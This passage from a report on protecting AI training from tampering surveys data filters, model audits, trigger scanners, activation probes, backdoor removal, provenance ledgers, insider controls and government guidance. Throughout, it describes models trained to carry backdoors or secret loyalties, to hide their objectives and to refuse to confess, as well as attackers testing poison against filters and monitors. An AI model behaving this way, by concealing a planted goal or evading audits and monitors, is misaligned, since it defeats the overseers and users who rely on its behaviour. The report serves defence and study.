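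The calculation also assumes that the filter catches a fixed share of the poisoned documents. Documents written for one backdoor share a trigger and a purpose, so a filter that detects one would probably detect most of the others, and might miss them all if it misses one.

Filters also raise false alarms. One that wrongly rejects 0.1% of good documents will discard one million from a set of one billion. That loss may hardly matter, since the rule-based filters for Olmo 3 discarded 76% of the starting pool. It would matter more if most of the lost documents were about one subject. For example, a filter for malicious code might also remove legitimate writing about computer security.

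Reading the rejected documents is much less practical than discarding them. If the same filter caught 150 of 250 poisoned documents, only about one in 6,700 of its rejects would be poisoned. A developer could therefore stop an attack without learning about it, which is another reason so few cases are known.

Fine-tuning sets are small enough for a language model to read every example. Lamerton and Roger tested such monitoring on the data they had used to make models loyal to a politician. They mixed the poisoned conversations with ordinary ones at three poison rates and drew 100 conversations at random from each mixture. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, then rated how concerning each conversation was, from 1 to 5.

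| Poison rate | Conversations rated 5 | Of those, poisoned | Poisoned conversations expected among the 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 (71%) | 12 or 13 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 (60%) | About 6 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 (33%) | About 3 |

The falling percentages make the monitor look worse at low poison rates than it probably was. It gave the top rating to two innocent conversations in every sample, a false-alarm rate of about 2%, and to roughly four in ten of the poisoned conversations one would expect overall. The monitor seems to have been about equally good each time, with less poison to find. (The numbers are so small that one or two different ratings would change this picture.)

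If the same rates held for a million conversations of which 0.1% were poisoned, the monitor would correctly flag about 400 and wrongly flag about 20,000, or about 50 false alarms for every real one. Lamerton and Roger point out that a single flagged example is enough to start an investigation. Finding one would still be practical at this ratio, because a reviewer who checked 100 flagged conversations would probably find a couple of poisoned ones and could then search for similar ones. With 250 poisoned documents among a billion, there would be about 200,000 false alarms for every real one.

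Lamerton and Roger's poison was also easy to recognise as harmful, since it showed an assistant encouraging extreme acts on a politician's behalf. A monitor would presumably be less likely to flag examples that taught a mild preference. Diluting the poison did little to weaken the attack. When the team added more ordinary conversations and kept the amount of poison roughly constant, the loyalty still appeared in 55.5% to 64.5% of the conversations that should have produced it. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) concludes that data-level defences are not enough alone, and recommends also inspecting models' internals and auditing models after training.

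### Auditing the finished model

In March 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues ran what they called an auditing game. As Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes it, one team trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective. The model exploited known biases in reward models, and the team also trained it not to reveal this. Other teams, who didn't know the objective, then examined the model's behaviour, its internal activity and its training data.

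Several teams found the objective and the biases that the model exploited. Their success relied heavily on samples of the training data, and the team without access to the data failed. According to Lamerton and Roger's summary of the game, interpretability methods, which examine what happens inside a model, could also recover the objective. They also report that asking the model about it directly never worked under realistic conditions.

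One team's failure is weak evidence, but audits may well be much harder without the training data. A developer that audits its own model normally has this data. Someone who downloads an altered open-weight model doesn't, and neither does a developer whose model an insider has replaced with a version trained elsewhere. In those cases, the attacker has the training data, which is the most useful evidence.

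In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI agent so they could repeat a similar test thousands of times. They made 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion parameters, and trained each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or a secret geopolitical loyalty. They trained each behaviour in four ways, then trained every model not to confess. The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. An audit succeeded if any guess was right.

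| What the investigator had besides ordinary chat | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Many pieces of raw text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Many conversations in which the model wrote the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Many answers for which the investigator supplied the opening words | 51.6% |
| Records of 50 test conversations from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
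| A tool that adjusts the model's internal activity to encourage honesty | 22.3% |

The three successful tools used a second model to write many varied prompts. When the investigator had to write the prompts itself, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat. The variety of prompts seems to have mattered more than the technique, perhaps because it gave the hidden behaviour more chances to appear.

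Interpretability tools performed worse than the best of these "black-box" tools, which use only a model's inputs and outputs. On the models where they helped most, five interpretability tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. Some tools had produced useful evidence when the researchers tested them separately, but the investigator used them too little, mistook noise for evidence or failed to draw the right conclusion. The investigator, Haiku 4.5, was a small model even when it came out in 2025, which may partly explain the poor results.

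An average success rate is a poor guide to how an audit would go. The best tool succeeded in 86.6% of audits of the easiest group of models but gave little advantage on the hardest, and the groups differed only in how the researchers had trained them. The investigator's instructions also stated that there was a planted behaviour to identify, so the percentages don't measure how often the investigator would report a planted behaviour in a clean model. A developer would need to know that rate before delaying a release.

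In Lamerton and Roger's outside tests, auditors found nothing until they knew which politician the models favoured. Even then, the most successful technique worked in only 17% of attempts.

Once auditors have a politician's name, they can compare test results for that name with results for others. When Lamerton and Roger also told the auditors what kind of conversation set off the loyalty, tests of one model drew out the behaviour in 18% of attempts with the right politician and in 4% to 8% with four others. The comparison is necessary because clean models can also look loyal when pressed hard enough. In one set of automated audits, the smallest model gave loyal-looking responses in 70% of conversations before any tampering.

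An auditor who doesn't know the name could try every combination of beneficiary and circumstance. Lamerton and Roger consider this too expensive for even a moderately broad search. At 20 automated conversations per combination, as in their audits, testing Banerjee's 25 high-priority candidates in 100 possible circumstances would take 50,000 conversations. A company about to release a leading model could probably afford that, but would find it harder to think of the right 100 circumstances.

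### Scanning a model file for triggers

An auditor who asks ordinary questions will find a rare trigger only by luck, so scanners look for evidence of the trigger in the model itself. In 2020 the American intelligence research agency IARPA began a programme called TrojAI to develop such scanners, first for image classifiers and later for language models. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes two approaches.

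Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights. It is fast and worked best on small models when the analyst had other models for reference. In large models, the traces of a backdoor became too faint to detect. Trigger inversion works backwards to find an input that makes the model misbehave. It was arguably more successful, especially as models got larger, but it takes far more computing. Reese and colleagues conclude that the number of possible text inputs makes traditional detection infeasible for today's large language models.

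*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that looks for backdoor triggers without searching every possible input. It relies on the paper's finding that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples used to plant the backdoor. The scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn, so that the model writes a likely user message itself. After 510 attempts with different settings, the scanner treats recurring pieces of text as candidate triggers.

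It then gives each candidate x a score:

L(x) = average over test prompts of (γA + δH + ζD)

A is the amount of attention the model pays to the candidate while it processes the rest of the prompt. H is the entropy, or unpredictability, of the text it goes on to write, and D measures how probable its normal answer remains. The constants γ, δ and ζ set the weight of each term. A real trigger tends to lower all three terms, because the model processes it almost separately from the user's request, the output becomes predictable, and the normal answer becomes improbable. The scanner tries the ten candidates with the lowest scores and reports a backdoor if any of them changes the model's answers enough.

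In tests on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, the scanner detected 36 of 41 (88%) backdoors that produced a fixed hostile reply and five of six that produced insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It missed backdoors when the trigger wasn't among the candidates or didn't score in the top ten. In one of the insecure-code models, the scanner found a phrase that didn't resemble the real trigger but more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code.

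That tolerance for inexact triggers helps defenders in general, because a scanner can often expose a backdoored model with only part of the trigger. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

These results are good, but the test was narrow. The team made 39 of the 41 fixed-reply models itself, and all 39 had the same trigger and the same reply. Thirteen clean models are also too few to show that the false-alarm rate is low. If the true rate were 20%, a test of 13 clean models would still have about a one in 18 chance of producing no false alarms. At a rate of just 1%, a site that scanned 100,000 clean models would wrongly flag 1,000 of them.

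The scanner assumes no knowledge of the planted behaviour, according to Bullwinkel and colleagues, but this is true only of its search for triggers. The final decision used one test for fixed replies and another for insecure code. The scanner could list "lighthouse" as a candidate trigger for the cooking assistant with the Alder backdoor and still clear the model, if neither test detected the recommendation of a brand of tea. The team suggests that others could add tests for more kinds of behaviour, but they would have to anticipate each kind.

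The team also compared its scanner with two earlier ones, BAIT and ICLScan. It detected 83.3% of 12 backdoored versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, compared with 76.9% for BAIT and 41.6% for ICLScan. No whole number of models out of 12 gives 76.9%, so BAIT may not have been tested on exactly the same set. Both earlier scanners did worse than their developers had claimed, which is a reason to wait for outsiders to test Microsoft's scanner as well.

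One outside team tested the idea behind the scanner in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026). The researchers built a model whose backdoor responded to an obsessive interest in a fictional series, and let the model write freely 512 times. Only one output was related to the backdoor, and that output wouldn't have activated it. They used one sampling setting and very short outputs, so this wasn't a full trial of the scanner. The result suggests that a model may leak a fixed trigger phrase more readily than a trigger that consists of a manner of writing.

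Bullwinkel and colleagues focused mainly on fixed triggers and acknowledged that an attacker could adapt to the scanner. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) notes that the scanner needs the model file, so customers who use a model through an online interface can't scan it. Microsoft recommends the scanner as one defence among several.

A positive result can also be hard to interpret. The TrojAI teams found that models often develop similar weaknesses by themselves, such as learning to associate cows with grass because most pictures of cows contain some. Reese and colleagues call these "natural Trojans" and warn that attackers could exploit them too. Detecting one reveals a real fault but doesn't show that anybody planted it. It was similarly unclear whether the behaviour CrowdStrike discovered in DeepSeek R1 had been planted.

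Detection also has theoretical limits. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that, if secure digital signatures exist, a malicious trainer can backdoor any classifier so that no efficient test of its inputs and outputs can detect the backdoor. They also proved that, if certain lattice problems are hard to solve, a trainer can backdoor a particular simple kind of network so that even full inspection of the weights can't efficiently detect the backdoor. These results apply to backdoors designed with cryptography and don't imply that the cruder ones people plant with poisoned data are undetectable.

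### Watching a model's internal activity

A developer that finds no backdoor before release can still monitor the model for signs that one has activated. In 2024 Anthropic researchers tested linear probes for this purpose on the company's sleeper agents. A probe takes the numbers a₁ to a_n that describe a model's internal activity at some point, and raises an alarm if the weighted sum w₁a₁ + … + w_na_n exceeds a threshold. The researchers chose the weights by comparing the model's activity on contrasting pairs of texts.

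According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the probes predicted when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave with an AUROC above 99%. This means that, given one prompt that led to misbehaviour and one that didn't, a probe would score the first higher more than 99% of the time. Some probes worked despite being trained only on general pairs of texts that didn't include the trigger.

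Bullwinkel and colleagues object that such methods need prompts that activate the backdoor, which a defender is unlikely to have. The objection is sound for someone examining a model before release, because a probe has nothing to detect until the trigger appears. It is weaker once the model is in use, because the attacker then has to supply the trigger.

False alarms would still far outnumber real detections if triggers were rare. If a trigger appeared in one of every ten million requests and the probe raised a false alarm on 1% of ordinary requests, the developer would get about 100,000 false alarms for each request that contained the trigger. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms, but the AUROC doesn't show how many triggered requests the probe would then miss. Lamerton and Roger also consider it an open question whether probes would work on models trained to deceive the probes.

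In *LLM Forensics* (2026), researchers at the French institute Inria studied harmless backdoors that made models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters switch from English to French or German. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many simpler patterns called features. Some features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly, but the features that detected a trigger did not always control the behaviour that followed.

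Companies increasingly need such tools because a model's written reasoning is becoming a less complete record of its thinking. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A monitor that reads only the written reasoning might have caught the backdoor in *Kerkoporta*, but such monitors may therefore miss more in future.

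As of December 2026, developers use interpretability as an extra check. Lindsey says that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from trying to understand neural networks completely towards safety work that could bring benefits within 6 to 18 months. The company now runs monitors on deployed models that are based on tools for translating a model's internal activity into text. The team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change by December 2025.

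Much of Anthropic's work responds to misbehaviour that nobody planted, including attacks by agents on real computer systems. The monitors used in this work might also notice a planted loyalty, but their success with accidental misbehaviour wouldn't prove that they could, because an attacker can test a loyalty against whatever monitors are available.

### Removing a backdoor and checking that it has gone

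The simplest way to remove a backdoor is to keep training the model on clean data. This works best when the data penalises the planted behaviour, as it did in Sanderson and colleagues' work but not in *Kerkoporta*. A developer who doesn't know what the backdoor does therefore can't choose the right data.

Targeted methods try to suppress a particular behaviour without knowing its trigger, though the developer still has to guess which behaviour to suppress. In targeted latent adversarial training, an algorithm alters the model's internal activity to push it towards some harmful behaviour, and the developer trains the model to behave well despite the push. Because the push is applied inside the model, the developer doesn't have to find the prompt that would trigger the behaviour. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that this method improved backdoor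 removal in the models tested, and concludes that specialised removal can reduce the risk where ordinary safety fine-tuning isn't dependable.

A developer who knows the trigger can target the behaviour more precisely. The Inria team stopped its models from switching language by disabling certain features, without retraining the models.

| Method | What the developer has to know | Results so far |
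|---|---|---|
| Ordinary clean training | Nothing | Removed some backdoors and left others |
| Clean training that penalises the planted behaviour | The behaviour | Nearly eliminated the backdoor in two experiments, though poisoned preference data could preserve it in one |
| Targeted latent adversarial training | The behaviour, but not the trigger | Better removal in the models tested |
| Disabling internal features | The trigger | Suppressed a harmless language switch |

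Removal can also damage a model. From 2022, in its second phase, the TrojAI programme worked partly on ways to neutralise backdoors while keeping models accurate. Reese and colleagues conclude that removing a known backdoor without harming normal performance is still an unsolved problem. The attempts reduced the threat, but researchers could not be certain that a model was completely free of backdoors.

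A developer that knows the trigger can check fairly well whether the planted behaviour has been removed. It can run thousands of prompts that contain the trigger and compare the results with a clean model's. If none of 3,000 such prompts produces the behaviour, the true rate on prompts of that kind is probably below 0.1%. The developer should also test variations on the trigger, since inexact versions often activate the behaviour too. It should repeat the tests after any later training, which can restore a backdoor, as it did in some of the rebuilt sleeper agents.

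Scanners help with removal as well as detection, because a developer can use a recovered trigger to test whether the backdoor is gone. But passing that test only rules out that one backdoor, and an attacker could have planted another.

A developer who doesn't know the trigger can't verify that a backdoor is gone by testing the model's answers, because training can hide the backdoor from such tests, as it did in some of Anthropic's sleeper agents. Removal of a broad secret loyalty is even harder to verify, because the loyalty has no single trigger to recover. A developer who suspected one might do better to return to a version of the model saved before the tampering, if the developer's records show when the tampering happened.

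## What developers and governments can do to protect training

Developers can return to a clean version of a model only if they did the necessary security work long before anyone suspected an attack. Banerjee and Aarne divide such work into four approaches: securing the systems that train and run models, auditing the data, auditing the finished model, and "AI control", or restricting and monitoring a model in use in case the other defences have failed. They consider all four underdeveloped. Researchers have tested filters and audits on tampered models, but the case for most other safeguards rests on reasoning and on experience with ordinary software.

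### Choosing and recording the data

Hu and colleagues, who planted a harmful command through pretraining data, suggest that developers prefer trusted sources and give less weight to anonymous web text. This would make comment sections and obscure websites less useful to outside attackers, who could still use Wikipedia or a well-known code repository. Hu and colleagues doubt that screening would stop the remaining attacks, because their poison was ordinary prose and a filter would have to catch nearly all of it.

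*AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the NSA, CISA, FBI and partner agencies in Australia, Britain and New Zealand, recommends a consensus rule for crawled data. For example, a developer might trust a picture's caption only if the same pairing appears on many different websites. This should work against someone who has bought a few expired domains, but it would work much less well against the comment campaigns that Graf and colleagues simulated, because a claim posted under thousands of articles looks like a consensus.

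Developers can keep provenance records for the data they collect. Banerjee and Aarne want these records to include the address and collection time of every web document, every filter and change applied to it, and, for synthetic text, the model that generated it. Recording the model matters more now that AI agents generate training data at the leading companies, because hidden traits pass most easily between models with the same starting weights. According to a start-up cited in RAND's *Data Provenance*, tracking typically begins when a company takes in the data, so the records can't show who edited a page before the crawler arrived.

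A record is useful against an insider only if the insider can't quietly rewrite it. The agencies recommend a signed, append-only ledger, to which people can add entries but not change old ones. A common design links each entry to the one before:

hₙ = H(entry n, hₙ₋₁)

H computes a fingerprint like those for the picture collections, and hₙ is the fingerprint stored with entry n. If someone alters entry 500, its fingerprint changes, and so does every later one. An insider who controlled the whole ledger could recompute them all, so someone outside the team has to keep a copy of a recent fingerprint. The agencies also want anyone who revises a dataset, including one used in post-training, to sign the new version. If the database fails its certificate check at the start of a training run, they advise aborting the run and auditing the database.

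The ledger mainly stops insiders, and intruders using stolen accounts, from adding data after the filters have run. It doesn't keep out poison from outsiders, because it would record 250 poisoned web pages like any others. But a developer that finds one poisoned page can use the ledger to look up everything else from the same source and see which models trained on it. The ledger also helps auditors. In the 2025 auditing game, the only team that failed was the one without access to the training data.

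Banerjee and Aarne would ideally also save the model itself at every training step, but they expect this to create major storage bottlenecks. At two bytes per weight, a model with a trillion weights fills about 2 terabytes. Saving it after each of 143,000 steps, the length of Pythia's training, would take about 286,000 terabytes. By comparison, ten trillion tokens of training text, at about four bytes each, would take about 40 terabytes.

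A developer could compromise by saving every thousandth state of the model, along with the training data in the exact order it was used, and recomputing the steps in between if a question arose. But repeating a training run usually doesn't produce exactly the same weights, so an auditor might not be able to tell tampering from chance. Banerjee and Aarne call for research into training runs that others can repeat exactly.

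### Limits on insiders

Banerjee and Aarne propose requiring more than one person to approve any change to a dataset or filter, and any model release. A similar rule for model weights might have prevented the tampering that ByteDance alleges. But software has to enforce the rule, or someone can get around it, as happened with xAI's review process for Grok's instructions.

Assigning approvers at random also makes it harder for corrupt engineers to approve each other's changes. Suppose 200 engineers have access to the training data and three of them work for a foreign intelligence service. If one of the three can choose who approves a change, they will choose one of the other two. If the system picks a colleague at random, the chance of getting an accomplice is 2 in 199, or about 1%. An honest approver still has to notice something wrong, which is hard when a few dozen bad examples sit among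 thousands of good ones.

Banerjee and Aarne also want companies to keep their filters secret and divide the work on them among separate teams, so that no single insider understands the whole process. This is meant to counter their 2028 scenario, in which spies study the filters before writing the poison. They admit that it would make researchers less productive, could lead to worse filters, and would concentrate power in the few people who know how everything fits together. To check the filters, they suggest planting known malicious samples that a working filter should catch. If the samples get through, somebody may have weakened or replaced the filter. Catching them shows only that the filter can still detect familiar kinds of poison.

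These measures do little to constrain a company's leaders, since both approvers may report to them. That would require someone the leaders can't dismiss to hold a copy of the ledger or a veto over releases.

### Contractors and downloaded models

Banerjee and Aarne advise developers to treat purchased data with extra suspicion, but say that researchers still need to work out how a supplier could prove that its data is sound. The 2025 guidance advises buyers to consider requiring a formal certificate that a dataset or model is free from known compromised data. This gives the supplier a reason to check, but because the certificate covers only known compromised data, an honest supplier with one dishonest worker could sign it in good faith.

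Recording which supplier provided each example is probably more useful. Sanderson and colleagues found that two poisoned datasets could together produce a backdoor that neither produced alone. A developer therefore has to test the datasets together, and then be able to retrain without one supplier's data.

People who download models can check a digital signature, which shows that the file came from a particular publisher and that nobody has changed it since it was signed. This stops impostors who copy a trusted developer's name, if users check the signature. It doesn't stop someone who alters an open-weight model and publishes it under their own name as an improvement, because that person's signature is genuine.

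Official advice on this part of the problem is fairly general. NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026) covers the risks of bought-in data, models, software, hardware and services. Australia's cyber security centre, ASD's ACSC (2025), lists agencies from seven other countries as partners in the guidance, which warns of hidden backdoors in models, according to Digital Watch's *NSA warns of AI supply chain risks in new cybersecurity guidance*. NIST (2025), the American standards institute, says in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that conventional scans of model files can find some problems, but that finding a planted backdoor requires new methods.

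### Checking that the audited model is the deployed one

Swapping the finished model bypasses every safeguard on its training, but it is one of the easier attacks to prevent. When the audit ends, the developer computes a fingerprint of the model file, and the people who approve the release sign it. The servers that run the model then recompute the fingerprint at intervals and compare it with the signed one. Banerjee and Aarne consider this the most promising defence against swaps. Ideally, they would have the hardware enforce the check, which should make it harder for an insider who controls the server's software to fake the result.

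Fingerprints protect against insiders and intruders who replace a model after its audit. They don't help if the model was poisoned before the audit, because the audited file already contains the poison. They also don't work during training, because the weights change at every step, leaving no fixed version to compare with.

The model's standing instructions need the same protection, as xAI learned with Grok, and so does every update. A company that releases a new version each week needs a new audit and a new fingerprint each week, and under commercial pressure it would be tempted to shorten the audit.

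### Limits on a deployed agent

Hu and colleagues think monitoring what an agent does is more practical than guaranteeing clean data. Their backdoor could do harm only by running a command, whatever the trigger, and the user's system can inspect a command before it runs. They suggest giving agents no more access than a task requires, running them in isolated environments, allowing only approved operations and asking a person to confirm risky ones. NIST similarly recommends treating a model as an untrusted part of a larger system. In guidance on AI agents released on 1 May 2026, American, Australian and other agencies advise organisations to start with lower-risk tasks, according to A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems*.

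These limits don't depend on who planted the backdoor or how, so they are the only safeguard here that works against all four kinds of adversary. They work best when the harmful act looks different from the agent's job, such as a coding agent deleting a user's files. They do much less when the harm comes from doing the job badly. A coding agent needs permission to write code, so permission checks won't stop it from writing code with a subtle security flaw.

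Anthropic's staff already read only a tiny share of what its agents do, so human confirmation has to be reserved for rare and serious actions. Other AI systems do the rest of the checking, and someone may have tampered with those too. Buying from several developers, as Banerjee and Aarne suggest governments do, would reduce that risk.

### Forethought's three situations

The value of each safeguard depends on which others a company has. Forethought describes three situations, which it calls Plans A, B and C.

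| | Audits the trained model | Prevents swaps | Tracks all training data | What an attacker would probably try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | Yes | Yes | Yes | Harmless-looking data that passes both the filters and the audit |
| Plan B | Yes | Yes | No | Poisoned data that appears in no record |
| Plan C | Yes | No | No | Replacing the audited model with a disloyal one |

Forethought's author suspected in January 2026 that the leading companies were in the Plan C situation. This is purely a security problem, and machine-learning research can't fix it, because an audit doesn't help if nobody audits the model that customers use. The author would devote only about 5% of new research effort to Plan C, to build alarming examples of disloyal models that might push companies to improve.

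Plan B blocks the easy route, but the defender still has to guess the password, because the attacker can choose any password and the data that would reveal it is missing from the records. The author doesn't expect audits to be reliable enough under those conditions, and the results of audits so far support this view. The author would therefore accept Plan B only as a temporary arrangement while companies build the systems for Plan A.

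Under Plan A, the developer can filter all the data before training and keep it for auditors. But an insider might test poisoned data against the filters until some gets through, or use access to the half-trained model to design the poison. To counter this, Plan A proposes restricting knowledge of how the filters work and treating data generated midway through training with extra caution.

Forethought proposes testing these defences in contests. One team tries to plant a dangerous behaviour and another tries to catch it, while the organisers gradually give the attackers more advantages, such as letting them insert more data or practise against the defences. If the defenders keep losing, the organisers add security measures one at a time to find the cheapest that would let them win. The author would put about 55% of new research effort into Plan B and 40% into Plan A. Plan B is more urgent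 because companies are most likely to be relying on it if superhuman AI arrives within a few years.

The author is fairly hopeful about the longer run and thinks companies are more likely than not to have reached Plan A by the time these attacks could be catastrophic. Very capable AI should make the engineering much quicker, but the agents building the ledger would then be among the systems that the ledger is supposed to keep honest. There may also be little time, because companies expect to hand their research over to AI soon.

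Moving from Plan C to Plan B seems to offer the most protection for the effort. It needs no research breakthrough, only fingerprints, signatures and servers that block anything without them.

Outsiders can't easily tell which companies have made that move. A company may have a safeguard but publish nothing about it, possibly for good security reasons.

### How official guidance compares with the evidence

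The May 2025 guidance is the most detailed official advice on poisoned data described here, though the agencies wrote it mainly for organisations that use AI rather than those that build leading models. Some of its advice is now outdated. The agencies suggest adding more clean data to outnumber a small number of poisoned examples, so that the model "forgets" them, but five months later Souly and colleagues showed that this hardly helps.

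The agencies also suggest that a gradual decline in performance is probably natural, while an abrupt change probably means an attack. That may be true of crude sabotage, but a dormant backdoor may not cause any decline.

They advise downloaders to discard any file that doesn't match its published fingerprint, though they acknowledge that this can't work for crawled web pages. The advice is sound, but following it would have thrown away most of the surviving pictures in the 2018 collection that Carlini and colleagues checked.

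The agencies also want data consumers to verify datasets before taking them in. CPO Magazine objected that this is practical for smaller, single-purpose systems but not really possible at the scale large language models need. The agencies partly concede the point, calling the filtering of data for large general-purpose models "a best-effort endeavor". They advise organisations not to use crawled data they can't check properly.

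More recent American documents concentrate on agents and use "super intelligence" (SI) where earlier ones used "AI". *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026) is a draft of a new edition of NIST's taxonomy, published on 9 November. It focuses on attacks on agents and is open for public comment until 18 December (NIST, 2026).

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test highly capable agents, including securing the monitors, keeping evidence and notifying the government. Johnson's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026) describes it as the federal government's most detailed guidance on securing the isolated environments where companies test models.

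The document covers agents that exceed their instructions, but its definition of an incident excludes actions directed by "any adversarial source", so an agent obeying a planted backdoor might not count. The two cases would be hard to tell apart early in an investigation, and the document's practices would help with both.

### Four proposals for the American government

Banerjee and Aarne argue that companies can't defend themselves against foreign intelligence services alone, and propose four things the American government could do.

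Banerjee and Aarne want government-led exercises in which intelligence staff try to break into AI companies' systems and private security firms try to corrupt models. Their precedent is a 1997 exercise, Eligible Receiver, in which an NSA team using only publicly available tools exposed serious weaknesses in military networks and critical infrastructure. One or two companies would volunteer in the first year, and by the third, participation could become compulsory for developers with large federal contracts. The attempts to corrupt models would use separate test systems to avoid ruining a real training run, but Banerjee and Aarne aren't sure these systems would be realistic enough. They also don't know how to run such an exercise for pretraining data, since the poison would have to last through all later stages of training. This gap is significant because pretraining data is the only route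 of attack open to everyone.

They also want NIST to write voluntary security standards with three levels of protection, adapted from RAND's framework for preventing the theft of weights.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | People | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Criminal groups, well-funded terrorists, disgruntled employees | About 10 | Up to $1 million |
| 2 | Ordinary operations by many foreign intelligence agencies | About 100, for a year | Up to $10 million |
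| 3 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | About 1,000, over several years | Up to about $1 billion |

Level 1 would come first because the higher levels need further research, so the earliest standard wouldn't be designed to stop the patient foreign service in the 2028 scenario. NIST's autumn publications cover only part of this proposal. The taxonomy provides a common vocabulary for later standards, and the October practices deal with responding to incidents rather than withstanding a particular class of attacker.

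Another proposal is a centre through which developers, data-centre operators and security agencies would warn each other about attacks. The White House's AI Action Plan had already called for a similar centre, led by the Department of Homeland Security, for industries that use AI. Banerjee and Aarne want the centre to include companies that develop AI. Developers have their own agreement through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, but the government isn't part of it. Antitrust law may also discourage rivals from telling each other about poisoned data, so the proposal includes explicit legal protection. In *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, Geller (2026) reported in October that the White House's latest AI security project doesn't include the department's cyber security agency, CISA, which is not a promising sign for a centre the department was supposed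 to run.

Banerjee and Aarne want government research agencies to hire three programme managers to work on detecting subverted models, securing AI infrastructure and controlling untrusted models. The detection programme would build on TrojAI.

### Cost, surveillance and secrecy

Banerjee and Aarne concede that many of their measures slow researchers down, which deters companies. They want research into less disruptive versions, and think government purchasing could reward companies that adopt them. If safeguards add 1% to the cost of a training run, they save the developer money when they cut the chance of having to repeat the whole run by more than one percentage point. Nobody knows whether safeguards reduce the risk that much. This calculation also leaves out harm to everyone except the developer, which is the main reason to expect companies to spend too little on protection.

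Protecting training against insiders means monitoring staff. Banerjee and Aarne recommend stronger insider-threat programmes, but they count executives among the most worrying insiders. Executives would usually control such a programme and could use it to find an employee who is about to report them. A company could reduce this danger by logging what people do to datasets and models instead of reading their messages, and by letting someone independent of management see the logs. It would catch fewer spies, though, because it would not see the conversations in which a foreign intelligence service recruits them.

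Keeping the details of filters and audits from attackers also stops outside researchers from finding weaknesses in them. Banerjee and Aarne propose classifying the results of the government exercises and sharing anonymised lessons among the participating companies. Under the 2025 guidance, developers of large models should provide evidence, such as test results, that their filters work. An outside auditor bound to confidentiality could check more than this evidence without publishing the details.

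Customers who distrust the developer itself need stronger assurance. Banerjee and Aarne propose technical proof that a user is talking to the stated version of a model, with the stated instructions. This would have exposed an unannounced change to Grok's instructions, but it wouldn't reveal a loyalty that the developer had trained into the stated version from the start.
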